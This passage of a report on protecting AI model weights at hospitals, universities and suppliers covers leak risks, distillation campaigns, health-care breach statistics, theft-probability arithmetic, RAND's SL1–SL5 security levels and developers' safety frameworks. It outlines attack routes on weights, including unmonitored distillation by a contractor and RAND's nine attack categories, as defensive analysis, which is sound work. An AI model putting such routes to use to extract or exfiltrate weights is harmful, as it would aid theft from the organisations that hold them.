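Commentators disagree about how bad a leak would have been. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, later argued that a leak would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk, pointing out that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but admitted to being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

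Lambert's inference doesn't account for the months defenders had spent using Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 appeared, so the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what attackers could have done in April. Victims also often discover break-ins late. But finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, as Lambert notes, and attackers still need to reach a victim who hasn't fixed it. The evidence doesn't settle whether the leak would have been a disaster, but it suggests that a lead of five or six months can be worth protecting when the model has a dangerous new ability.

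A supplier whose weights leak can lose only the sales it would have made before customers had a free alternative, plus any that depend on service or regulatory approval, which a thief can't easily offer. An honest hospital won't buy a stolen X-ray model, so the more likely commercial danger is that a competitor will use the weights to improve its own product.

### Distillation and other ways abilities spread

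Competitors can also learn from a model without stealing its weights, mainly through distillation. To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own weaker model on them until it answers similarly. Companies routinely do this with their own models to produce cheaper versions.

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk reports that their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The advisory also describes how the companies disguised their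 requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes, but object to using it to extract restricted abilities from competitors' models. They also claim, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. That claim is harder to establish than the traffic itself, because a count of queries doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from the answers.

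If the agencies are even partly right, keeping weights secret while selling access to the model only delays the spread of its abilities. The current gap between open and closed models would also depend partly on how easily developers can distill the closed ones. If American companies learned to block distillation, open models might fall further behind, and a stolen copy would keep its value for longer. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plan to counter distillation will worry Chinese developers much.

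A model's weights are still more useful to a thief than its answers. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation does not reproduce the full abilities of American models, although it yields cheaper ones from which developers can strip protections, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A thief with the weights has the whole model. The thief can also distill it more effectively than a customer could, because nobody can limit the number of questions and the thief can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word. Online services disclose these probabilities only in part, if at all.

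Distillation can be harder for a supplier to detect when its closed model runs on a hospital's server. The supplier normally watches for suspicious patterns of questions on its own servers, but it may never see the questions that hospital staff ask. A contractor with access to the hospital's network could question the model for weeks and train a copy on its answers without touching the weights file. Securing the file therefore achieves less if anyone on the network can query the model without limit.

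Abilities also spread as other developers independently build similar models and make them smaller. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Size matters when comparing a stolen model with a public one. A stolen model that runs on a single GPU could still be useful to a criminal who wants to work offline, even if an equally able public model exists but is too large for cheap hardware.

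### Why a leak differs from an open release

Weights can't be recalled after either a leak or an open release, but a developer that plans a release can prepare the model first. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in the model's training data before it published the weights. OpenAI retrained its open gpt-oss models for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and reported that even these versions stayed below its thresholds for high-risk abilities.

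The supplier of a closed model has less reason to take such steps because it can rely on filters and monitoring that run outside the model. A thief who copies the weights does not get these safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add that legitimate developers have reputations, legal duties and customers to worry about, which do not restrain a thief in the same way.

The difference in preparation between open models and leaked closed ones depends on how much the developers of open models prepare them for release. Removing harmful examples from training data can work far better than adding defenses afterward, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite. Moonshot used a version of this method, but its model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Fasano and colleagues say that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. A leaked closed model would not be much worse prepared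 than GLM-5.3.

A more consistent difference is that the thief may be the only outsider with a copy. Nobody else then gets the benefits of an open model, such as cheaper access or independent research, and defenders may not know they need to prepare. By contrast, government testers and Anthropic had both published assessments of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities by the end of September, so anyone responsible for a network could read them.

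A single thief may do less damage than thousands of people with the same model. A gang that uses a stolen model only for its own attacks can harm a limited number of victims, although it may hurt them more because they don't expect it. If the gang sells copies or posts the weights online, the leak becomes more like an open release, with whatever preparation the supplier had already done. A holder can't know in advance which will happen, so it shouldn't count on the milder outcome.

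### Making the comparison for a particular model

A holder can test whether a public model is equivalent to its own by trying both on its own work. The radiology department could run a public X-ray model on several hundred old images with known diagnoses, then compare its errors with those of the supplier's model. If the public model does as well, the hospital has a good argument for lighter security terms when it renews the contract. Until the supplier agrees, the hospital has to meet the terms it signed.

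The university laboratory's biological design model needs a different comparison, because the concern is what the model could help an outsider do. Someone who knows both the biology and the public tools has to judge whether the model adds a dangerous ability that those tools lack. If nobody can tell, the laboratory should assume that it does, because a leak of a dangerous model could lead to deaths, while guarding a harmless one wastes only some staff time. The laboratory should repeat the comparison perhaps twice a year, since a new public model can change the answer.

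The hospital doesn't need to compare the adapter that drafts discharge letters with public models. Keeping the adapter secret protects patients, whose records remain just as sensitive when a better model is public.

A hospital may save little by giving up the secrecy of its model's weights, even when an equivalent model is public. The prompt log and the index of patient records are on the same server as the weights, and protecting them already requires most of the same passwords, updates and network controls. The existence of a public equivalent matters most when a supplier asks for further protection, such as special hardware or a separate locked room. If public models will match the hospital's model before the equipment arrives, the supplier should have to justify the expense.

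## Estimating the chance of a breach

How much a holder should spend on security depends on how likely a break-in is and how much harm it would do. There are no good statistics on the theft of model weights from hospitals or universities, so an estimate has to start from thefts of personal data. American health care documents these better than most industries.

### Breaches of patient records

American health care providers, health insurers and the vendors that handle patient data for them must report breaches to the US health department (HHS), which publicly lists those affecting 500 or more people. A breach is any access, use or disclosure of patient information that violates the privacy rules and compromises the information's security or privacy. The definition covers misdirected letters as well as hacking, but excludes data that the organization had encrypted to an approved standard.

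The latest full year, 2025, had the most breaches so far. The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025* gives 772 large breaches, affecting 139.7 million people, in the register as of June 2026. Conduent, which does back-office work for health care organizations and government agencies, accounted for 62.2 million of those people.

Healthcare data breaches affected almost 34 million people in the first half of 2026, 22 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to The HIPAA Journal's *June 2026 Healthcare Data Breach Report* (2026). But in July and August, the six largest entries in the HHS Office for Civil Rights' register added another 39 million, including 15 million from the dental insurer DentaQuest.

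A few huge breaches dominate these totals, so the number of breaches is a better guide to how often organizations get hacked. It changes much less from year to year, and fell by only 6 percent in the first half of 2026.

The reported numbers of people affected also keep changing after publication. An organization that has not finished counting by the 60-day deadline must give an estimate, and many enter 500 or 501 as a placeholder. Conduent first reported 42,616 people, less than a thousandth of the current figure. *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another count that ended far above the victim's earlier filings.

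The public register leaves out breaches that affected fewer than 500 people, which include most of the hacking that organizations report. For 2024, HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* lists 534 large hacking incidents and 885 small ones. Most of the other small breaches, more than 74,000 in total, were mistakes or snooping by staff. Some victims report nothing. Researchers cited in Open Minds' *6,468 Personal Health Information Data Breaches Reported To Feds* attribute part of the undercount to underreporting and a reluctance to disclose ransom payments.

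### Breaches at vendors

The largest breach in the register began in February 2024, when criminals attacked the payment processor Change Healthcare with ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* gives a final count of 192.7 million people affected, which the company confirmed 20 months after the attack. Andrew Witty, then head of Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that the intruders had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal. The portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

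The attack on Change Healthcare distorts the statistics on vendors. In the HHS figures for 2024, vendors filed 16 percent of the reports on large breaches, and those reports covered 85 percent of the people affected. Without Change Healthcare, the vendors' share of people affected falls to about 29 percent.

A breach at one vendor can expose many small organizations at once. In February 2025, intruders spent 12 days in the systems of DermCare, a company that manages dermatology practices. The breach affected patients of more than 70 clinics.

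The register classifies a breach by who reported it, not where it happened, so it does not cleanly separate vendors from hospitals. Vendors filed 14 of the 66 reports in June 2026, or 21 percent. Rosanes (2026), in *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches*, puts vendor involvement at 43 percent for the first half of the year. The periods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from hospitals reporting breaches that happened at their vendors.

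### What breaches cost and how often they disrupt care

The best-known figures on the cost of breaches come from companies that sell security products. IBM (2026) reports an average of $4.99 million per breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, which covered breaches at 602 organizations worldwide between March 2025 and February 2026. Health care had the highest average of any industry for the 13th year in a row, at $6.64 million (Diaz, 2026).

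All 602 organizations in the study had suffered a breach, so its data can be used to estimate the cost of a breach but not the likelihood of one. Its average cost for health care is also a poor estimate for a rural hospital, since many of the health care organizations studied are probably much larger.

Ponemon also surveyed 705 health care IT and security staff for the security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint's *2026 Study on Cyber Insecurity in Healthcare* (2026) found that 97 percent of the organizations had experienced at least one cyberattack in the previous 12 months (covered by Alder, 2026, in *Healthcare Cyberattacks Increasing and Having a Greater Impact on Patient Care*). An attack need not expose any records, so this figure is not the chance of a breach.

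Proofpoint surveyed organizations about four types of attack, including ransomware and the takeover of cloud accounts. On average across the four types, 74 percent of the organizations attacked reported disruption to patient care. Each organization's most expensive attack of the year cost $4.2 million on average.

The FBI received 460 reports of ransomware attacks on health care in 2025, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. Critical manufacturing was second with 355. Ransomware locks the systems it reaches, so a hospital is probably more likely to lose the use of its AI server for a week than to have the model stolen.

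### Universities and small firms

The figures for universities and small firms are less informative. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), which draws on notices that HHS and state agencies publish, counts 279.5 million people affected by breaches in education in the first half of 2026. One attack on Canvas, an online learning platform that schools nationwide use, accounted for 275 million of them. Without it, the total for education would be about 4.5 million, compared with 20.2 million for health care.

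That health care figure is well below The HIPAA Journal's 34 million for the same six months, although both sources use the HHS register. This may be partly because the Clearinghouse counts some vendors under business services, a separate category with 25.1 million people. Its data also have large gaps, since only 21 states publish the breach reports they receive and the public record omits the cause of one breach in three.

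The HHS register includes breaches at small firms but does not give a breach rate for them. Its entries from the summer of 2026 show that being small does not keep attackers away. They include hacking attacks on a family chiropractic practice in Maine, which affected 5,000 people, and on a single doctor's practice in Texas, which affected 17,017.

### How intruders usually got in

Many intruders trick an employee or log in with a stolen password. Phishing messages trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items* reports that phishing was the most common way in for the fourth year running in IBM's study. The largest breach reported to HHS in June 2026 began with a phishing email at Xsolis, which sells AI software to hospitals. HHS investigators often found that organizations had introduced multi-factor authentication only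 after a breach.

A break-in at a customer can also spread to its supplier. In 2025 intruders obtained login details through an incident at a customer of Veradigm, a medical records company. They used the details to get into one of Veradigm's own storage locations, which held data on 2.7 million people. A supplier of closed weights faces the same risk if a hospital's login also works on the supplier's systems.

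More than 20 percent of the organizations in IBM's study reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were weaknesses in the surrounding systems. Compromised applications, plug-ins and programming interfaces accounted for 27 percent, and misconfigured cloud services for another 27 percent. Attackers also hijack model servers left open to the internet.

Some intruders copy far more data than a typical model file contains. The Interlock gang claimed to have taken 941 gigabytes from Kettering Health, an Ohio health system, in 2025. Another gang claimed 2 terabytes from PIH Health in California. The model at University Medicine Magdeburg is roughly 180 gigabytes, about a fifth of the smaller amount.

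### The record of stolen weights

None of these statistics measures the theft of weights. The HHS register records where the exposed patient information was, such as on a server or in email, and has no category for AI models. If an intruder copied only a public model that had never been trained on patient records, the hospital would have no breach to report. The HIPAA Journal's account of the Xsolis breach lists names, Social Security numbers and treatment details among the exposed files. Even if the intruder had also copied the company's models, a notice to patients would not normally mention it.

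Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and the breach statistics for 2026 do not include one. IBM's figure of more than 20 percent covers applications as well as models, and IBM does not report that any attackers copied weights.

Criminals may have had little reason to steal model weights, because patient records are useful for extortion and many models are public. A closed model is more attractive, since a gang could threaten its supplier that it will publish the weights. In IBM's study, 31 percent of ransomware attacks already used intellectual property to put pressure on the victim.

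### A rough estimate for one hospital

The HHS register allows a rough estimate of how often hospitals get hacked. The 100 entries from June 22 to August 28, 2026 include nine from hospitals or hospital groups, and seven of those were hacking incidents. That is about 38 hacking incidents a year. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, so the chance for each is about 0.6 percent a year.

The true chance is probably higher. If hospitals account for the same share of small hacking incidents as of large ones, the estimate rises to about 1.7 percent. Unreported break-ins would raise it further, as would hospital groups that file one report for several hospitals. The estimate is also based on only seven incidents, and the monthly total for all organizations can vary widely. It fell from 71 in March to 47 in April, according to The HIPAA Journal's *April 2026 Healthcare Data Breach Report*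 (2026). Assuming 3 percent a year seems reasonable for planning, if a little cautious.

The chance that an intruder, once inside, reaches the weights is much harder to estimate. In four of the seven hospital hacks, the hospital listed email as the location of the data, and someone who reads a mailbox may never reach the AI server. Hackers who took data on 5.6 million people from Yale New Haven Health in 2025 did not get into its electronic medical record system. These cases suggest that many intruders reach only part of a network, but they don't show how often intruders reach AI servers.

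If the yearly chance of a break-in is 3 percent, and an intruder who gets in has a 10 percent chance of taking the weights, the yearly chance of theft is 0.3 percent. The 10 percent is an assumption, and it would be much too low for a hospital that uses the same administrator password on every server.

For a hospital with the only copy of a fine-tuned model, that risk is small compared with the 3 percent chance of any kind of breach. If a breach costs $6.64 million, the figure in IBM's study, a 3 percent chance means an average loss of about $200,000 a year. The hospital faces most of that risk whether or not it runs an AI model.

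### Many copies of one model

A supplier that installs the same closed model at many hospitals faces a much greater risk, because a theft at any one of them ends the model's secrecy. Let p be the yearly chance of theft at each site and n the number of sites. Each site avoids a theft with probability 1 − p. If the sites are independent, the probability that all of them avoid one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

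P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.3 percent, the chance that at least one site is breached in a year is about 14 percent for 50 sites and 45 percent for 200. The table shows how much this chance depends on the two assumptions.

| Chance of a breach at a site | Chance that the intruder reaches the weights | p | At least one theft, 50 sites | At least one theft, 200 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
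| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 3% | 10% | 0.3% | 14% | 45% |
| 3% | 30% | 0.9% | 36% | 84% |

The risk also grows over time. If nothing changes, 50 sites that each have a 0.3 percent chance of theft per year have a 53 percent chance of at least one theft within five years. A supplier can reduce the risk by installing fewer copies or by protecting each copy better. Going from 200 sites to 50 reduces the risk about as much as cutting the chance of theft at each site to a quarter.

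These assumptions could be right even though no thefts have been confirmed. If each site had a 0.3 percent chance of theft per year, 1,000 sites would have a 95 percent chance of at least one. A year without a known theft would be good evidence against the 0.3 percent figure only if about 1,000 sites held closed weights and would have noticed and disclosed a theft. Probably fewer holders than that watch their servers closely enough to notice one.

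The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that thefts at different sites are independent. If all 200 hospitals run the model on the same server software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can try that flaw at all of them. An attacker could do the same with a stolen password for the supplier's remote maintenance. Thefts would then tend to happen together, as when a single intrusion at DermCare exposed the data of patients at more than 70 clinics.

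Suppose, as an extreme case, that each site still has a 0.3 percent chance of theft a year, but that the only way in is a shared flaw, which an attacker always uses at every site. The chance of at least one theft among the 200 sites then falls from 45 percent to 0.3 percent, but a single attack takes the weights from all 200. The average number of thefts stays at 0.6 a year. The supplier would prefer the shared flaw, since it loses its secret with the first theft anyway. Patients have more to fear from it, because the same attack could expose the records at every hospital.

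In practice, shared software is more likely to add a way in than to replace the existing ones. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance each year that an attacker uses a shared flaw to take the weights from every site. With 200 sites, the supplier's risk rises only from 45 to 46 percent. Each hospital's risk rises from 0.3 to 2.3 percent, and most of it now comes from software the hospital did not write and may not be able to inspect.

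## Setting a security level the holder can reach

The chance of theft at a site depends partly on which attackers its defenses can stop. Several leading developers describe this using the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND proposed in a 2024 study of weight security. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a system should withstand, and the study lists the measures this would probably take.

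RAND wrote the scale for companies that train the most advanced models. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from such companies, and none of the groups of interviewees it describes came from hospitals or universities. The study includes on-premises deployment at a customer among the settings where weights need protection, but it doesn't list separate measures for the customer.

### How RAND sorts attacks and attackers

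RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, which it grouped into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code, often through a flaw in software that the victim has not updated
- compromising existing credentials, for instance by tricking an employee into revealing a password
- undermining the access control system, such as by breaking the encryption behind a login
- bypassing access control altogether, through a wrong setting or a less protected copy of the file
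- attacks specific to AI, including distillation and flaws in the software that runs models
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or picking up a computer's radio emissions
- physical access, from a planted USB device to an armed break-in
- attacks through the supply chain, meaning vendors, their equipment or borrowed code
- human intelligence, which covers bribes, extortion and planted employees

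Nearly all of these attack routes have real precedents. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one route. Good encryption, for example, won't stop a bribed administrator who has the key.

The experts also estimated the chance that a single operation using each attack would succeed against an average technology company with basic defenses. Tricking staff had a 40 to 60 percent chance of success even for amateurs, and more than 80 percent for criminal gangs. Exploiting a less secure copy of sensitive data had a 20 to 40 percent chance for amateurs, 40 to 60 percent for gangs and more than 80 percent for state hackers. Success means getting closer to the weights, though the thief may still be several steps away. The estimates are rough averages of opinion, and they don't show how often anyone tries, so they can't replace the yearly chance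 of theft.

RAND divides attackers into five classes, and each security level is meant to stop one class and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
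| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

These budgets date from 2024, and AI has since made some attacks cheaper. In Epoch AI's research, GLM-5.3 produced Firefox attacks for roughly $1,000 each, which is within an amateur's budget. The amateur would still have to reach the hospital's server, but a security level that was adequate against a given budget in 2024 may no longer be adequate.

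### What each level requires

SL1 is ordinary good practice. The organization encrypts the weights, limits access to staff who need it, logs who opened the file and requires multi-factor authentication. It installs updates within two weeks, or within a month for systems that are hard to interrupt. One person can be the whole security team. RAND considers SL1 too weak to reliably stop anyone but the most trivial attackers.

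SL2 requires good practice everywhere. The weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and staff either block stray copies or search the network for them regularly. Anyone who works with the weights directly logs in with a hardware security key, a small device that resists phishing much better than a code sent by text message. Laptops and phones get security updates within 7 days and production systems within 21. An outside firm tries to break in, and qualified people are on call day and night. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

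At SL3, the organization assumes that an attacker already has some access, as an employee or through a flaw nobody else knows about. It keeps a few centrally managed copies of the weights on dedicated machines. Even authorized users can't freely read and copy the weights, and most use an interface that runs the model but makes copying hard. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data they can take out, and would let at most 20 people make copies. Two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. The organization checks every employee's background and rescreens those with access every six months. It also hires elite testers to find a way in, and gives them employee logins and the system's design. It maintains two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

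SL4 requires keeping the weights on physically separate machines, using hardware to limit outgoing data, and adding confidential computing. It also requires four independent layers of security and a security team of about 100 people. SL5 requires eight layers, armed guards and, for most work on the weights, a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

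The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The levels that concern a hospital therefore have the most expert support.

### What a hospital with two security staff can reach

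Suppose two of the four IT staff at the 300-bed hospital work on security. The table sorts the main measures into those these two could carry out alone, those they could buy, and those they have no realistic way to get. RAND does not price its measures, so the sorting is a judgment.

| Level | Measure | For the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypted weights, limited access, access log, multi-factor authentication | Alone |
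| SL1 | Yearly internal security review | Alone |
| SL1 | Firewall and antivirus software | Buy |
| SL1 | Updates within two weeks to a month | Alone for the AI server; out of reach for old medical devices |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers; regular search for stray copies | Alone |
| SL2 | Separate network for guests | Alone |
| SL2 | Hardware security keys; a system that stores encryption keys safely | Buy |
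| SL2 | Staff training and phishing drills | Buy |
| SL2 | Break-in test by an outside firm | Buy |
| SL2 | Qualified responders on call day and night | Buy |
| SL3 | Few copies, few people with access | Alone |
| SL3 | Frequent comparison of software with a clean reference copy | Alone |
| SL3 | Two people approve each sensitive change | Alone, unless one is away |
| SL3 | Separate machine for the weights | Buy |
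| SL3 | Interface that runs the model but hinders copying | Buy, if the supplier offers one |
| SL3 | Security rules enforced on every connected device | Out of reach |
| SL3 | Insider program with repeated screening | Out of reach |
| SL3 | Elite outside testers with a large budget | Out of reach |
| SL3 | Security team of at least 24 | Out of reach |

Staffing is the clearest obstacle to SL3, because hospitals will not hire a security team of the required size to protect a chatbot. RAND sets that size at two dozen people or 5 percent of the organization's headcount, whichever is larger. The small hospital would need at least twelve times its present team. University Medicine Magdeburg, with about 5,500 staff, would need 275 people.

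Even SL2 is too much for two people without outside help. If they alternated weeks on call, each would be on call for half the year. Staffing a desk at all hours takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. RAND accepts an external team, so the hospital can pay a monitoring company instead. RAND also advises small and medium-sized organizations to rely on large, trusted security platforms, because anything they build themselves is more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

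Old equipment prevents a hospital from meeting another part of SL3 across its whole network. RAND wants the organization to enforce its security rules on every connected device, including printers and thermostats, but a patient monitor that the manufacturer no longer supports can't run the required software. The hospital could comply only on a small network that contains little besides the AI server.

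A realistic target is therefore SL2 for the AI server and the accounts that control it, with the help of several purchased services. This is less than full SL2, which covers the whole organization because an intruder can start from any computer in it. Meeting this target should stop an opportunistic hacker, and probably a ransomware gang that moves on when its first attempts fail. It is not designed to stop a gang that spends months on one hospital, or a nurse who looks up a neighbor in the index of patient records.

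RAND generally recommends finishing one level before starting the next, but a small hospital has good reason to take three SL3 measures early. The first two are limiting the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access to them. Both take very little effort when perhaps three people need access, and RAND lists both among its urgent priorities for developers. The third is comparing the installed software with a clean reference copy. RAND puts this check at SL3 because its levels rank protection against theft. For the hospital's public chat model, where integrity matters most, the check should also cover the weights and come near the top of the list.

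The hospital should also depart from RAND's priorities where they conflict with keeping the service running. At SL5, staff may not break a security rule even to repair a system that is down. That rule suits a company guarding a dangerous model, but it could harm patients in a hospital whose doctors depend on its model. The hospital needs a backup of anything it can't replace, such as its fine-tuned adapter, although each copy gives a thief another target. One encrypted copy on an offline disk is a reasonable compromise.

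RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the security levels to the research methods behind AI models, which an employee can give away in a conversation. Most hospitals have no such secrets. But the experts in that study rated some attacks as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, because they succeed mainly through defenders' mistakes, such as exposed passwords, wrong settings and access left open to former employees. Closing a departing employee's accounts on their last day takes a few minutes.

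A university group that invents its own training methods has more to learn from the study, because it may need one security level for the weights and another for the methods. Securing the weights doesn't protect a method that the group's students describe at conferences. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a supplier whose X-ray model leaks could also lose part of its know-how.

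The right security level depends on the item. SL2 seems adequate for the adapter that drafts discharge letters, since a thief who wants patient records would get more from the medical record system. If the weights of the university's biological design model could help someone make a toxin, the laboratory should plan for at least criminal gangs and insiders, which means SL3. A laboratory that can't reach SL3 shouldn't keep the weights on its own machines.

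### When the supplier's copy is better protected than the hospital's

Suppose the supplier of the X-ray model protects its own copy at SL3 and advertises this to customers, but installs the model at 50 hospitals that are at SL1 or SL2. A gang that wants the weights can attack the weakest hospital, so it has no reason to spend months attacking the supplier.

The supplier's claim to SL3 fails by RAND's standard. At SL3, the limits on copying apply to every interface to every copy of the weights, and any outside provider that could access the weights must have security that matches the organization's own. RAND also warns in general that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy, even if security is otherwise comprehensive. The supplier could defend its claim only if confidential computing kept the hospital's copy unreadable at the hospital.

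The supplier gains little by improving only its own defenses, as the arithmetic from the previous section shows. If the yearly chance of theft is 0.3 percent at each of the 50 hospitals and 1 percent at the supplier, all independent, the chance of at least one theft is 14.8 percent a year. Making the supplier's own copy ten times safer lowers the total to 14.0 percent. Helping the hospitals cut their risk by a third, to 0.2 percent each, lowers it to 10.4 percent.

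A supplier may try to close the gap by requiring SL3 in the contract. The small hospital should refuse, because it would be committing to a security team of at least 24 people and would be in breach from the first day. A list of specific measures, such as hardware security keys for administrators and a limit of one backup, would serve both sides better because the hospital can carry them out and the supplier can check that it has.

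### What developers now promise

At least 12 AI companies have published or announced safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. These frameworks describe how a company will test its most capable models and protect them, including against theft of the weights. Many of the measures are voluntary. The report also cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found companies did worst on weight security.

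*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. None of the 12 is mainly a medical software company, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the supplier of its X-ray model has made any public promise about weight security.

Most of the policies tie stronger protection to capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) now commits the company to a standard called Security Level 2+ for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this standard is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

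Google had previously set plain SL2 for models that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it recommended SL4, but only as a step for the whole field to take together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes both passages.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. It introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025 out of concern that a new model could help people make such weapons. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that under version 3 these protections continue for Anthropic's models and must now cover insider threats. The policy's recommendations for the industry include SL4. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because it could otherwise fall behind.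 The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, still includes recommendations for the industry.

Google and Anthropic both promise to defend their most dangerous models against roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, and treat SL4 as something for the industry to adopt together. A supplier that demands SL3 for an X-ray model is therefore asking a hospital to stop about the same attackers that these companies plan for when protecting their most dangerous models. A hospital offered a closed model from a leading developer should ask whether the developer's commitment covers copies at customers' sites or only the copies the developer holds.

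*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for the highest level, SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority state operations. Their group, the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft is mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, when a model may be worth more for internal research than as a product.

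For holders, the draft mostly shows which models they will not receive. It requires the weights to stay in sealed-off parts of a network with no outside connections. Each part must fit in one building, and every site on the network must meet all the SL5 requirements, including construction rules based on those for American intelligence facilities. The network is for development, training and the developer's own use. A developer that followed the draft could not install one of these models at a hospital.

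### Whether a level shows how secure a system is

Critics can object that a label such as SL2 shows which measures an organization has adopted, not how well it would resist an attack. This objection has some force, because RAND assigned measures to levels based on expert opinion, and nobody has shown that sites at SL2 lose weights less often than sites at SL1. Organizations that spent heavily on security, including Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies, have still suffered severe breaches.

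The same label can also stand for different defenses. Google said its earlier framework followed the goals and principles of RAND's levels but not their specific measures. Its new Security Level 2+ is meant to defend against attackers in RAND's third class, despite the 2 in its name. A customer who compares suppliers by number alone could easily pick the less secure one.

RAND anticipated part of this objection. It says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and warns that a fixed list can distract an organization from its own needs. The objection can be answered because RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop, and treats the measures as an estimate of the minimum. From SL2 upward, it also requires outsiders to try to break in. From SL3 upward, they must test each layer of defense separately, and if one layer fails, the whole system counts as having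 failed.

This reply works only for organizations that carry out the tests. A hospital that has met every other requirement for SL2 but never had its server attacked in a test doesn't know how well it would resist a real attack. It can still use the list to find where it falls short. For example, even a certified hospital may not notice a theft by someone with a valid password if it keeps no log of who opened the weights.

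A supplier or auditor can learn more about a hospital's security from two documents than from its security level. The first lists the measures the hospital lacks and the reason for each gap. The second is the report of the latest break-in test, including its date and what the testers were allowed to attack. The scope matters because a test of the hospital's public website reveals very little about its AI server.

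## Choosing where the model runs

A holder that can't reach the security level a model needs can sometimes run the model somewhere else. The simplest arrangement is the supplier's own online service. A cloud provider such as Google Cloud can also run the model in a private, rented account that only the holder's users can access. A sealed appliance is a vendor-managed server built so that nobody on site can read the weights inside it. A holder can also run closed or open weights on servers it manages itself.

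| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can read the data | Who installs updates | What a break-in exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's online service | Supplier | Holder; supplier, within the contract | Supplier | At the holder: whatever a stolen login opens. At the supplier: weights and many customers' stored prompts |
| Private cloud account | Supplier and perhaps the cloud provider | Holder; possibly the cloud provider and the supplier | Cloud provider; holder for its own settings and software | Data in the account; closed weights only if the provider itself is breached |
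| Sealed appliance | Nobody on site, if the hardware protection works | Holder | Vendor for the software; often the holder for the hardware | Saved prompts and document indexes |
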